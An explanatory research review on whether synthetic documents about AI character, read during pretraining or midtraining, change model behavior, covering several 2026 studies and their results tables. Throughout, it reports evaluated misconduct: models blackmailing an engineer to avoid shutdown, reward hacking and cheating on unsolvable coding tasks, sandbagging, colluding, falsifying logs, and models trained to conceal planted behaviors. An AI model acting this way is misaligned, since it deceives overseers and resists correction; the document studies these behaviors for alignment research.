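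Each of the test's 4,174 questions describes a dilemma and offers two actions, one of them misaligned but tempting. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 2,671 of the questions from articles, blog posts and similar sources. For each of these, they generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation chose well, and about as many in which it chose badly. They made no documents for the other 1,503 questions, which came from textbooks.

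| Model | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| No added documents | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |

The documents about good behavior helped equally on questions with and without matching documents, which is evidence against the view that models learn only wording. The documents about bad behavior raised misaligned choices only on questions with matching documents. But adding such documents only in midtraining raised misaligned choices to 67 and 60 percent, and adding them in a short stage after midtraining raised them to 74 and 68 percent. These models saw about 500 million tokens of the documents, a tenth of what the first models saw, so the timing mattered more than the amount.

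The questions without matching documents may still be too similar to the rest to test transfer well. The same model wrote both groups in the same format, from writing on AI safety. A commenter on the forum version of *Alignment Pretraining* suspected that much of the effect came from how similar the questions were to the documents. Another experiment by Tice and colleagues gives this some support. They midtrained a model on 881 million tokens of fiction that portrayed AIs favorably, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. The fiction helped much less than the documents based on the test scenarios, although there was more of it. Tice and colleagues accept that the documents' similarity to the questions may be the main reason, but suggest that fiction also helps less because it spends many words on plot and scenery.

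The scenario documents also narrate an AI making the right choice and rejecting the wrong one, so they are partly demonstrations. The models scored almost the same on a questionnaire about broad personality traits, and the team concludes that the documents may have a "fairly narrow effect on general personality". Each condition had only one training run, so the error bars show how much scores vary with the prompt, not with the training seed.

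The advantage was still large after post-training. With a prompt that called the model helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about good AIs chose badly 9 percent of the time on the questions with matching documents, against 34 percent for the baseline model without added documents. The model trained on documents about bad AIs also did better than the baseline, at 21 percent. Its developers suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to train away. With the same prompt, OLMo 2, a public model with 7 billion parameters, scored 8 percent, so a low score on this test does not require special documents. OpenAI drew on the same collection of documents in the midtraining described earlier, which had no clear effect on models acting as agents.

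### Advice about animals

Values are harder to test with two options because a model can hold them to different degrees. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh tried to make Llama 3.1 8B more compassionate toward animals. They generated documents by randomly filling a template from lists of 50 institutions, 40 subject areas and eight document types. According to the template, researchers had found that ordinary training as a helpful assistant leads an AI to care about non-human beings.

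The team tested the models on 26 questions, such as how a city could move a colony of foxes out of a park. A language model graded each answer on the criteria that applied, such as whether it offered a less harmful option. After training on about 3,000 documents, the instruction-tuned Llama scored 76.8 percent. A copy trained on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers scored 40.4 percent. The team trained this copy only on the assistant's short replies, so it learned from 0.19 million tokens, while the model trained on documents learned from 5.12 million. The 36-point gap could therefore come from the form of the text, the amount, or both.

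Another of their experiments has a better control, a model trained on documents about urban density made by the same procedure. It scored 44.8 percent, against 55.7 percent for the model trained on the animal documents. The content of the documents accounts for this 11-point difference. The base Llama model scored about 10 percent before this training, so most of the improvement had nothing to do with animals. Changing which language model wrote the animal documents, while keeping the same template, moved the score by 8 to 9 points in single training runs.

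The animal documents also made the model more compassionate toward people, whom they never mentioned, so the model learned more than a set of phrases about animals. But the grader judged only what the model wrote. The documents deliberately repeat expressions such as "welfare considerations", and a model that had picked up this vocabulary might score higher without caring more about animals when it had to act. In the paper, the advantage of documents over question-and-answer pairs shrank to 6 points after 2,500 unrelated chat examples and to half a point after 5,000, although a forum post on the project is titled *Document tuning instills durable animal compassion in LLMs*.

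### Documents compared with example conversations

The Gemini team measured knowledge of a trait separately from behavior. To test knowledge, they asked questions such as "What are three important values?" and counted how many answers matched the traits in their account. To test behavior, they used four harder settings. In one, Gemini played a therapist while another model, playing a client with delusions, tried to get Gemini to agree with the delusions. In another, Gemini had access to tools and strong incentives to break its constraints.

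Their first midtrained models could name the traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. After the team improved the documents, midtraining helped in most of the four settings. Finetuning on example conversations helped in all four, and the effects of the two methods often added together. This supports the view that poor text causes some of the failures, but the team changed many things at once and did not test them separately. They had also spent weeks without a positive result, partly because midtraining often damaged the model's other abilities, and a model that could no longer use tools could look like one that refused to misuse them.

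AuditBench compares training on documents with training on conversations for the same behaviors. Its developers trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to play PRISM-4, each with one of 14 behaviors, which include flattering the user, faking solutions to impossible programming problems and quietly favoring Russia's interests. For each behavior, some models trained on 40,000 documents and others on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behavior. The test prompt said that the model was PRISM-4 and did not mention the behavior, just as the Pangolin test gives only the chatbot's name.

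In 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behavior, every model showed that behavior more strongly than the untrained Llama. This appears to be the clearest success for descriptions at a large scale, whereas GPT-3 scored zero on answering in German. But before the test, the team had trained all the models to hide their behaviors, and that training included 1,000 demonstrations of the behavior. The scores of the models trained on documents therefore don't show the effect of descriptions alone, although the team reports that the documents were enough to produce the behavior initially.

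Training on documents gave the models a description of their behavior that they could repeat, as well as the behavior itself. Before concealment training, all the models trained on documents often admitted to their behavior, while most of those trained on conversations did not do so reliably. Some of the difference remained afterwards. With the milder of two forms of concealment training, an automated investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behavior in 40 percent of runs on the document-trained models and 34 percent on the conversation-trained models.

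### The effects on one scale

None of these experiments measured the ceiling by putting the description in the prompt. The table below instead uses the end of each test's scale, which is 0 percent when the documents should lower the score and 100 percent when they should raise it. The real ceiling is probably less extreme, so the last column probably understates the share of the gap closed.

| Source and model | Training text | Control | Score, control to trained | Change in points | Share of possible change |
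|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, largest model | 149.9 million tokens, Claude hacks | No documents | 4.7% to 9.1% | +4.4 | 5% |
| Same | 92.3 million tokens, Claude never hacks | No documents | 4.7% to 3.5% | −1.2 | 26% |
| Hu and colleagues, Haiku | 149.9 million tokens, Claude hacks | No documents | 4.1% to 7.2% | +3.1 | 3% |
| Same | 92.3 million tokens, Claude never hacks | No documents | 4.1% to 2.9% | −1.2 | 29% |
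| Tice and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters, matching questions | 5.5 billion tokens, good AIs | No added documents | 44.7% to 9.2% | −35.5 | 79% |
| Same, other questions | Same | No added documents | 39.6% to 5.9% | −33.7 | 85% |
| Same, matching questions | 5.5 billion tokens, bad AIs | No added documents | 44.7% to 50.8% | +6.1 | 11% |
| Same, other questions | Same | No added documents | 39.6% to 40.1% | +0.5 | 1% |
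| *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Llama 3.1 8B | Documents on animal welfare | Documents on urban density | 44.8% to 55.7% | +10.9 | 20% |
| Same, instruction-tuned | About 3,000 documents | Question-and-answer pairs | 40.4% to 76.8% | +36.4 | 61% |
| Same, after 5,000 chat examples | Same | Same | 51.7% to 52.2% | +0.5 | 1% |

The Gemini and AuditBench teams show their behavior scores in charts, so the table leaves them out.

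Rows from different sources are not comparable, even in the last column. Random guessing would be wrong half the time on Tice and colleagues' two-choice test, so documents have a lot of room to lower the score. Reward hacking in Hu and colleagues' tasks was rare from the start, and their classifier may have counted some harmless answers as hacks. The animal score is an average of graded points, so a rise of 11 points does not mean the model behaved well in 11 percent more situations. Comparisons within a source are safer. For example, the 1.2-point fall in reward hacking is smaller than the 4.4-point rise but covers more of the available range.

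The largest changes in the table come from tests of what a model says an AI should do or what advice it gives. Results on Hu and colleagues' tasks, the table's tests of action, changed by less than 5 points, and the result for the most serious act changed by 0.07. Differences in model, text and test could also explain this contrast, so evidence from within a single project is more convincing. Hu and colleagues' largest model wrote about maximizing reward in 6.8 percentage points more of its responses but hacked in only 4.4 points more, and Gemini learned to name its traits before it showed them. None of these projects gave the same model both a described dilemma and the real situation, with tools and files, which would show directly how much of a stated choice carries over into action.

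## Whether the change survives later training and reaches realistic tests

Many of the changes described in the last section appeared in models that had only light further training after being trained on the documents. A commercial model goes through much more training, including long runs of reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, and its users give it files, tools and half-finished work. Documents about an AI's character are of little use to developers if their effect disappears during that training or shows up only on two-option questions.

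Traces of training documents can survive post-training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) compared two copies of the open model OLMo 2, one of which was trained on extra documents in midtraining, and gave both the same official post-training with the same data in the same order. The first copy kept about nine-tenths of the raw trace left by the extra documents, which testers can use to detect whether a model was trained on a given text. Post-training did change which documents stood out, since a document's trace before and after it correlated at only 0.32. Researchers still have to test the model's behavior separately.

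### Reasoning training after stories of good and bad AIs

The most direct test of whether the change survives later training is a March 2026 OpenAI experiment by Tomek Korbak and colleagues. They trained one copy of a pretrained model, about the size of OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini, on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which fictional AIs face a temptation and choose well. These documents came from the collection that Tice and colleagues had released. They trained a second copy on 230,000 documents in which the AIs choose badly, such as one where an AI checking another AI's code notices a security flaw and keeps quiet about it. They gave a third copy neither set.

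All three copies then went through the same reasoning post-training, with supervised examples followed by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked. The team left out safety training because it could have strengthened or hidden the effect of the documents. The finished models scored about equally well on graduate-level science questions and competitive programming, so a difference in general ability can't explain a difference in behavior.

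On the multiple-choice dilemmas that Tice and colleagues had written, the copy trained on documents about good AIs scored highest, the copy without documents came next, and the copy trained on documents about bad AIs scored lowest, as expected. The gaps were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found, and all three models scored much higher than theirs. The gaps were smaller still on the questions without matching documents.

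The chat tests covered seven kinds of behavior, including compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models, deception in conversations drawn from real ChatGPT traffic, and a scenario in which a model can blackmail a person to avoid being replaced. The two copies trained on documents scored about the same on five of the seven. The documents about good AIs worked better on the blackmail test, while those about bad AIs worked better on a benchmark of difficult ethical tradeoffs in fields such as health and law. Both copies did at least as well as the copy trained without documents on every chat test, and substantially better on those two.

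The agentic tests included scenarios from Apollo Research, in which a model can secretly break rules or underperform on purpose, and programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, such as one that demands an impossibly short program. Of the three copies, the one trained on text about good AIs did best on two tests, one on collusion between agents and one on falsified logs, and worst on a test that involved checking a long document. Averaged over all the agentic tests, the three copies did not differ significantly.

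OpenAI tentatively suggests that documents about AI misconduct may make the subject more salient to a model, whichever way the stories end, so that it learns good behavior faster during reinforcement learning. Scores on every chat test except blackmail rose during that stage, but the explanation remains a guess because OpenAI had no run with documents that discuss AI behavior without taking a side. OpenAI also suggests that the documents may help a model notice when it is being tested, in which case it might behave well only on tests.

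The team names two limits of its design besides the amount of text. The experiment used only fictional scenarios, and the effects of documents introduced earlier, during pretraining, might last longer. Each condition also had only one training run, so a small gap on a single test could be chance.

One of the dataset's creators replied in a forum comment that the results were more encouraging than they looked. The differences on multiple-choice questions had lasted through heavy reinforcement learning, both sets of documents had helped in chat, and the documents about good AIs had helped on the agentic tests closest to their subject. The creator said the team had made the dataset in about three days to answer a narrow question, and was confident that better documents would improve agentic behavior more. But the creator also conceded that changing agentic behavior through descriptions seems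 to be harder, and that most of the effect probably came from salience, not from giving the model a character.

The concession matters more for transfer, because if a story about a deceitful AI improves behavior as much as a story about an honest one, the model has not adopted the character in the story. The successes on selected agentic tests are weak evidence in the other direction, since the same copy came last on another test and the team could not tell a real pattern from ordinary variation between runs.

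### Documents about Claude's constitution

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic two months later, reached a more favorable conclusion. The work aimed to reduce agentic misalignment, in which a model with access to tools takes a seriously harmful action to protect its goals. In the best-known scenario, a model learns from a company's email that the engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair, and it can threaten to expose him. Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed the engineer in up to 96 percent of trials.

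The documents discussed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how it wants Claude to think and behave. Language models wrote them as blog posts, papers, podcast transcripts, essays, and fiction about AIs that live up to the constitution. The constitution did not contain the test scenarios, and the stories were not about blackmail. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or their base models. Anthropic had pretrained these models before it published the blackmail scenario, so their pretraining data could not have included accounts of it. After training on the documents, the models trained on a small, general set of chat transcripts.

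With a large collection of documents that emphasized the stories, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent. In a related experiment, a mixture of more than 300 million tokens lowered the rate from over 60 to 25 percent, and the rate was still falling as the collection grew to 350 million tokens. Adding about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) to the other documents reduced blackmail and similar behavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories only showed an AI handling a hard conversation with a user.

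The team also examined whether the models had merely memorized the constitution. Across many trained models, those that recalled it better also gave better answers to open questions and blackmailed less often. This doesn't show that better recall caused the better behavior, because the models had read different amounts of text, and more text would be expected to improve both. A gap also remained between what the models reported as Claude's views and what they reported as their own, even in Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's flagship model in late 2025. In a related test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

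To see whether the improvement would last, the team prepared four versions of a smaller model. One was trained only on general examples. The other three were trained first on the constitution documents and then on general examples, on examples of harmless behavior, or on answers about the model's own values. All four then went through reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmlessness. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that the versions that started out better aligned stayed ahead throughout. Kutasov and colleagues go further and say that the documents and the reinforcement learning strengthened each other's effects.

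This is good evidence that the change survives one kind of later training, but that training pushed the models in the same direction as the documents. The team chose those tasks because they were the most likely to reduce misalignment. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, which OpenAI used, does not reward a model for following its constitution. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their documents would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed scoring when training rewards it.

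They also turned each document into a user's question and an assistant's answer. Models trained on these conversations recalled the constitution less well than models trained on the documents, but did almost equally well on open questions. The best conversations instead showed the assistant giving careful advice to a user with an ethical problem. Training on 3 million tokens of them reduced misbehavior about as much as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the tests. In those scenarios, training on responses that only turned down the temptation lowered the misbehavior rate from 22 to 15 percent, while responses that also explained the ethical reasons lowered it to about 3 percent.

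Anthropic reports that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have not blackmailed anyone in this evaluation. This doesn't isolate the effect of the documents either. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 directly on scenarios similar to the test, and trained its later models on a combination of constitution documents, advice conversations, and more varied reinforcement learning. Those models also went through full commercial training, so the combined effect of these methods survives it, but the documents' contribution is unknown.

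Other work from 2026 gives partial support. *Constitutional Midtraining*, by Cho, Tice and colleagues, attributes gains in alignment to the presence of the constitution's content in its subtitle. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, by Khursheed, Sosis and Roger, studies models trained to stop refusing requests. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which training on one kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in general. The paper reports that training in a consistent character reduced the problem. Character training can include example conversations and reinforcement learning as well as documents, so this result is weak evidence about documents alone.

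### Reinforcement learning that rewards breaking the rules

Later training can also work against the documents. For example, a developer might train a model on documents stating that it never cheats, then reward it by mistake for cheating on coding tasks. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) studied this case in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, using gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters.

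The team wrote a constitution with five rules, which told the model to avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer certain cheeses and favor America. The last two are easy to measure because the original model had neither preference. The team taught the constitution in three steps, first with documents about it, then with supervised training on answers that followed it, and finally with reinforcement learning in which another model scored answers against it. Afterwards the model almost always chose the listed cheeses and the American option.

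The team then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests reworded as mathematics problems, while still rewarding it for refusing the plain versions. After 60 training steps, the share of new reworded requests that drew harmful answers had risen from 8 to 82 percent for the original gpt-oss-20b, and had reached 60 percent for the models that had learned the constitution. Those models had nearly caught up with the original after 120 steps. Continuing to reward them for following the constitution on some other prompts held their rate at 65 percent.

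A variant that had never learned the rule against harm resisted for about as long as the others, so the description of that rule can't explain the delay. Something more general about the character training must have caused it. Anyone who looked only at the first 60 steps could have mistaken the resistance for the effect of a rule the model had read.

The constitution did change how the models justified their answers. The trained models still had the rules available, but in 92 percent of their harmful answers they argued in their written reasoning that the rules did not cover the request. One model classed a homemade blade as "just a small weapon". The original gpt-oss-20b argued this way in 34 percent of its harmful answers and often treated the request as an ordinary optimization problem.

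A second experiment rewarded cheating on coding tasks. The original model's rate of cheating on one set of unsolvable programming problems rose from 3 to 38 percent, and the models with a constitution learned to cheat there too. Mixing in questions about the constitution, including some about not gaming a metric, did not reduce the cheating. The new training did not include short writing tasks with an obvious loophole, such as a thank-you note that earns points for each grateful phrase. On those tasks, the models with a constitution still cheated about half as often as the original. They also mostly kept their preference in cheese after both kinds of training, but often lost their preference for America, even when the team kept rewarding it.

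Khursheed and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found lasting effects because the later training in those studies did not reward the opposite behavior. They note that their setup is artificial, because every coding task allowed cheating and they deliberately rewarded harmful answers. They also trained only one model per constitution, so differences between the constitutions could be due to chance.

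### What could explain the disagreement

All three teams used a version of the blackmail scenarios, or of the wider set of tests they come from, so their results are easier to compare than they seem from the headline conclusions.

| Team | Text about AI character | When the model read it | Training between the documents and the test | Result on the shared scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 340 million tokens of stories in which AIs choose well | After pretraining | Supervised examples and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and questions | Better than no documents, though documents about bad AIs did at least as well as none |
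| Kutasov and colleagues | More than 300 million tokens about the constitution, including stories | After pretraining | General chat examples | Blackmail fell from over 60 to 25 percent |
| Khursheed and colleagues | Documents on a five-rule constitution | After the developer's full post-training | Supervised answers and reinforcement learning on the constitution | Harmful actions about as frequent as in the original model, or somewhat more so |

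OpenAI and Anthropic both used more than 300 million tokens, so the amount of text doesn't separate them. Their results on blackmail also don't conflict in direction. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic didn't train a copy of its model on stories about badly behaved AIs, so salience may explain some of its drop in blackmail. Salience probably doesn't explain all of such a large drop, but nobody has measured its share.

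Content is a more plausible source of the difference. OpenAI's documents show AIs in thousands of separate dilemmas, while Anthropic's describe a single character, named Claude, and the reasons for its choices. Kutasov and colleagues attribute much of their success to these reasons. Khursheed and colleagues tested the effect of reasons with three constitutions: one with no reasons, one in which the rules bound the model because the constitution assigned them, and one that derived four of the rules from loyalty to America. Models trained on the three behaved much alike, both before and after the training that rewarded rule-breaking. This result limits the claim about reasons but doesn't refute it, because a justification based on national interest may be a poor substitute for an ethical one.

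The studies differed most in their later training. At Anthropic it rewarded harmlessness, and the documents' effect lasted. At OpenAI it did not target character, and the effect remained only on the tests closest to the documents. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded the opposite behavior, and with gpt-oss-20b the documents slowed the learning of bad behavior only briefly. The type of training may also matter. Baines and colleagues gave a model documents about their shipping charter, then trained it on a task in which following the charter and making money led to the same choices. In later tests where the two conflicted, a model that had learned the task from supervised examples followed the charter 34 points more often than a control. The difference was 8 points when the model had learned the task by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Li and colleagues, who substantially reduced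 agentic misalignment with documents about a model's specification, followed the documents with alignment training, which OpenAI left out.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tested whether it matters when in pretraining a model is trained on the documents. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens each. About a tenth of the documents contained inserted comments, short passages in which an assistant reflects on the text in light of a constitution. One model was trained on these comments throughout pretraining and another on the same comments only at the end. All the models then received the same supervised post-training.

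The model trained on the comments from the beginning followed the constitution better than the model trained on them late, and it chose the risky option in AI dilemmas about 19 points less often. The late-trained model was harder to trick into harmful answers than a model never trained on the comments, but it did no better on the dilemmas. In smaller models, trained on 100 billion tokens, the gap between early and late training on the comments was only about 4 points, so researchers working at that scale could have concluded that timing hardly mattered.

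These results support OpenAI's suggestion that earlier documents might last longer, with two qualifications. The comments were in the first person and displayed the assistant's judgments, so they were closer to demonstrations than to descriptions. The advantage on dilemmas also depended on post-training examples in the same style as the comments, and much of it was lost with ordinary examples.

Minder and colleagues also trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples unrelated to character. Every model then followed the constitution less well, but those trained on the comments early still followed it better than the others. Adding 3,000 of the earlier safety examples to the chemistry data reversed most of the decline. The team did not test reinforcement learning, the stage where OpenAI's documents had little effect. They measured values by comparing the probabilities of fixed answers,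 because models this small often hedge or refuse when they write freely.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the kind of test. Training on documents has consistently given poor results on coding tasks that invite cheating, and OpenAI found no clear benefit on them. Khursheed and colleagues taught models never to game an evaluation. Even before being rewarded for cheating, these models cheated about as often as the original gpt-oss-20b on one set of unsolvable coding tasks, though they cheated less on short writing tasks. Kutasov and colleagues instead measured blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. A model that recognizes the ethical dilemma in such a case has a good chance of recalling what it read about its character. A failing unit test looks like an ordinary part of the job, so a model can cheat on it without treating the choice as an ethical one.

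## What happens when later examples omit or contradict a described rule

Khursheed and colleagues deliberately rewarded rule-breaking throughout a training run. A developer is more likely to reward it by accident, in a few examples among thousands. Many of the rules a developer describes will also have no examples. Baines and colleagues designed their shipping experiments to test both situations. A model reads about a charter, then sees examples that either omit parts of it or contradict it.

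### One docket with two answers

In the invented world, AI clerks assign trade runs to crews. Each clerk works from a docket, a list of runs and the crews that have bid for them. The charter's rules determine every assignment, and cost is not among the criteria. A crew qualifies if its skill at least equals the run's difficulty, it has done fewer than three runs that week, and it holds any specialty the run requires. Among qualifying crews, the run goes to the one with the fewest runs that year. Ties go to the crew that has waited longest since its last run, then the one with the most deferrals that quarter, and finally the one with the lowest registry rank. The competing motive is profit, which always favors the crew with the lowest total quote.

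One of the team's training prompts describes a five-day run for three sailors that has a difficulty of 4 and requires skill in tide timing. All five crews have that specialty and have done fewer than three runs that week. A crew's quote is the sum of a fixed fee, a daily rate for each sailor and some supplements. The quote for the crew Kest is 40 + 20 × 3 × 5 + 65 = 405 coins. The last column below shows an invented variation in which Kest's fixed fee is 400 instead of 40.

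| Crew | Skill | Quote in the team's docket | Quote in the variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kest | 5 | 405 | 765 |
| Uvara | 2 | 510 | 510 |
| Ilyan | 3 | 795 | 795 |
| Jorra | 2 | 815 | 815 |
| Aldren | 3 | 890 | 890 |

Only Kest is skilled enough, so the charter requires Kest in both dockets. In the team's docket Kest is also the cheapest, so a clerk who cared only about profit would make the same choice, and the correct reply, "Assignment: R328=Kest", doesn't reveal the clerk's motive. In the variation, the charter still requires Kest, but a clerk who cared only about profit would choose Uvara. Kest then costs 1.5 times as much as the cheapest crew, which is about the average ratio in the team's tests.

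The team trained the models first on documents, then on general instruction-following examples, and finally on 8,192 dockets with answers. One copy's documents described clerks who follow the charter, another's described clerks who maximize profit, and a control copy's were ordinary pretraining text. The team then tested the models on new dockets where following the charter and maximizing profit lead to different answers.

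The main results come from GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, after four passes of training on 47.5 million tokens of documents, or 190 million tokens in total.

### When 164 examples favor profit

The table shows how often each copy of GLM-4.5-Air chose the charter's crew. In an ambiguous docket, like the team's, both motives lead to the same crew.

| Examples in the last stage | Read about the charter | Control | Read about profit |
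|---|---|---|---|
| All ambiguous | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 164 of 8,192 favor profit | 13% | 5% | 0% |
| 164 of 8,192 favor the charter | 92% | 77% | 38% |
| All favor the charter | 98% | 98% | 92% |

When every example was ambiguous, the copy trained on documents about the charter followed it 53 percentage points more often than the control. If the 98 percent in the last row is the ceiling, the documents closed 87 percent of the gap between the control and the ceiling. Replacing 2 percent of the examples with ones that favored profit cut the difference to 8 points, or 9 percent of the gap.

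So few examples could do this partly because the other 8,028 dockets fit both motives equally well, so only the 164 showed which one to follow. In the control column, those 164 moved a model that had never read about the charter from 37 percent to 5 percent, and 164 examples of the opposite kind moved it to 77 percent. "Two percent" therefore understates the contradiction, because no example in that run clearly supported the charter. The documents also lost most of their effect in a balanced mixture, where 10 percent of examples favored the charter, 10 percent favored profit and the rest were ambiguous.

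Documents about profit had a more lasting effect. The copy trained on them chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time after ambiguous examples and 46 percent of the time after 164 examples that favored the charter, compared with 9 percent for the control. Profit may be an easier motive to keep because the clerk only has to compare totals, and the control already leaned toward profit. This was the only case in which Baines and colleagues saw a model significantly resist the contradictory examples.

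Training on more documents strengthened the described motive when the later examples were ambiguous, but made little difference when they contradicted the charter. With ambiguous examples, Gemma 3 27B followed the charter 48 percent of the time after 5 million tokens of documents and 75 percent after 190 million. With 164 examples favoring profit, it scored 5 percent at both amounts, while GLM-4.5-Air scored 13 percent after 190 million tokens and 17 percent after a billion.

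The team then set the price of the charter's crew at different multiples of the cheapest quote. After ambiguous examples, the copy that had read about the charter kept following it even when this became expensive. The 164 contradictory examples made it sensitive to cost, so it followed the charter much less often as the price rose.

None of this showed in conversation, where the two versions gave nearly identical results on every test. The team gave both a multiple-choice quiz on the seven clauses that can decide between crews, and asked them in open questions how they would pick a crew. To see whether the charter's rules would turn up outside shipping, the team also asked how to break a tie between two equally qualified nurses. Other questions set a fairness policy against a cheaper supplier.

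### Rules that no example shows

Developers create contradictory examples by mistake, but missing examples are unavoidable. To study the effect of missing examples, Baines and colleagues used documents that covered all seven clauses of the charter, but left the weekly limit of three runs and the tie-break on deferrals out of the last stage. This time every example unambiguously followed the charter, but the right answer never depended on either of those two clauses.

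The control and the copy that had read about the charter both scored close to 100 percent on the five clauses that the examples showed. The examples were enough to teach those clauses without the documents, which made a difference only on the other two.

| Model | Control | Read about the charter | Gain in points | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 19% | 53% | 34 of 81 | 42% |
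| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 26% | 37% | 11 of 74 | 15% |

The shares assume a ceiling of 100 percent, so they may be slight underestimates. Even so, GLM-4.5-Air broke the weekly limit or the deferral rule in almost half the dockets where those rules determined the correct decision. It had trained on thousands of documents that described both rules and on thousands of examples in which clerks followed the rest of the charter exactly.

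Some of this gain came from demonstrations inside the documents. About half of the charter documents worked a case through to a decision. In one memo on a disputed run, four crews are tied on runs that year and on days since their last run, and the run goes to Pearltide because it has four deferrals. The matching descriptive memo explains that the crew with more deferrals comes first and why clerks should not skip this step.

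Replacing the worked cases for the two missing clauses with descriptions reduced the gain in both models. Baines and colleagues write that it fell "by a factor of 0.73" for GLM-4.5-Air and 0.35 for Gemma, which is ambiguous. If those fractions of the gain remained, the remaining gains were about 25 and 4 points. If those fractions were lost, the remaining gains were about 9 and 7 points. Description alone still had some effect on either reading, but which model lost the larger share of its gain depends on the reading.

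A companion experiment on Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters gives clearer numbers. The team removed the worked cases for all seven clauses and finished with ambiguous dockets. The control followed the charter 22 percent of the time, the model that had read only descriptions 37 percent, and the model that had read the usual mixture of documents 65 percent. Worked cases accounted for 28 of the 43 points gained over the control. The descriptive documents still contained some examples. The memo on deferrals mentions a crew with three and a crew with one, so text with no illustrations might do worse.

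### The same dockets under reinforcement learning

Up to this point, the models learned the task by copying correct answers. To test reinforcement learning, the team needed a model that could already reason in writing, so they trained the 26-billion-parameter base version of Gemma 4 on the documents and added the resulting weight changes to the publicly downloadable assistant version.

They trained this model on ambiguous dockets in three ways. With supervised examples, the copy that had read about the charter had a 34-point advantage according to the paper's discussion, as mentioned earlier, but a 20-point advantage in its full table of results (40 percent against 20 percent). With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, both copies came to prefer the cheaper crew, and the advantage was only 8 points. When the model could write out its reasoning, the copy that had read about the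 charter already followed it moderately more than the control did before any reinforcement learning, and 256 steps of training slightly reduced that advantage.

These comparisons are somewhat biased in favor of the charter documents, because one model was trained on 190 million tokens of them, while the control was trained on only 50 million tokens of other text. OpenAI also found that its documents lost much of their effect after reasoning training.

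Training on the ambiguous dockets rewarded both motives equally, so it did not contradict the charter. One possible reason for the drift toward profit is that a model under reinforcement learning settles on whatever method most easily earns the reward, and adding up five quotes takes fewer steps than checking seven clauses in order. Baines and colleagues did not test this explanation. Some models quoted the charter in their reasoning and then picked the cheaper crew, and the researchers could not tell whether these models had forgotten some of the rules or were ignoring them.

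### Python 4

The team repeated the test of missing examples with a made-up version of Python. The documents describe Python 4 as a recent release with eight unusual rules. Later examples showed four of them: every line ends in two semicolons, functions write results into a dictionary instead of returning them, variables need a stated amount of memory, and list indexing starts at 1. The examples never showed the other four, which make `AND` and `OR` uppercase, require underscores in large numbers, let `@` multiply nested lists, and make a negative index drop an item from a list.

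The documents alone had a strong effect here. The table gives the share of short test problems in which each model used the required rule, with larger models given more text.

| Model | Rules shown later, before examples | After 1,024 examples | Rules never shown, before examples | After 256 examples | After 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 12 billion parameters | 16% | 83% | 48% | 25% | 9% |
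| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 39% | 88% | 60% | 59% | 24% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 76% | 91% | 75% | 68% | 50% |

Controls that had read nothing about Python 4 used the rules missing from the later examples at most about 1 percent of the time. The documents therefore produced transfer to writing code, although they contained many code samples and so were partly demonstrations. The models then used these rules less the more examples they saw. The examples never needed the rules, but they did not break them either, because the team kept only solutions that an interpreter for Python 4 ran without errors or warnings.

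Baines and colleagues call this surprising. A model might learn from the examples that Python 4 is ordinary Python with four changes, and an example that leaves out a rule would then be weak evidence against it. The effect also varied by rule. GLM-4.5-Air's use of uppercase `AND` and `OR` fell from 65 to 22 percent, while its use of underscores in large numbers rose slightly, from 57 to 63 percent.

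A test that checked only whether the programs worked would have missed the decline. Success rose on full coding problems whose reference solutions used the missing rules, but the models' solutions almost always avoided those rules. For example, they multiplied two matrices with nested lists instead of `@`.

Reinforcement learning gave a different pattern. The team started with a version of Gemma 4 that hardly used any of the rules and rewarded it for programs that ran correctly on problems needing only the four demonstrated rules. Its use of the demonstrated rules rose above 70 percent, while its use of the undemonstrated rules rose to about 20 percent and then levelled off. The low starting point may explain why use of the undemonstrated rules did not fall.

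### How much the results can support

Most of the results come from one training run per condition, in the Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and GLM-4.5 families. Each docket score rests on 3,000 decisions, so the uncertainty comes from differences between training runs. The fall from 90 to 13 percent is far too large to be an accident of one run, and similar collapses occurred in the two Gemma models that had learned to follow the charter. The 11-point gain on Gemma's missing clauses is less secure, because four controls for that model, which differed in how much ordinary text they were trained on, followed the charter between 26 and 43 percent of the time after ambiguous examples. Apart from repeating the last stage on one smaller model, the team did not measure how much chance contributes.

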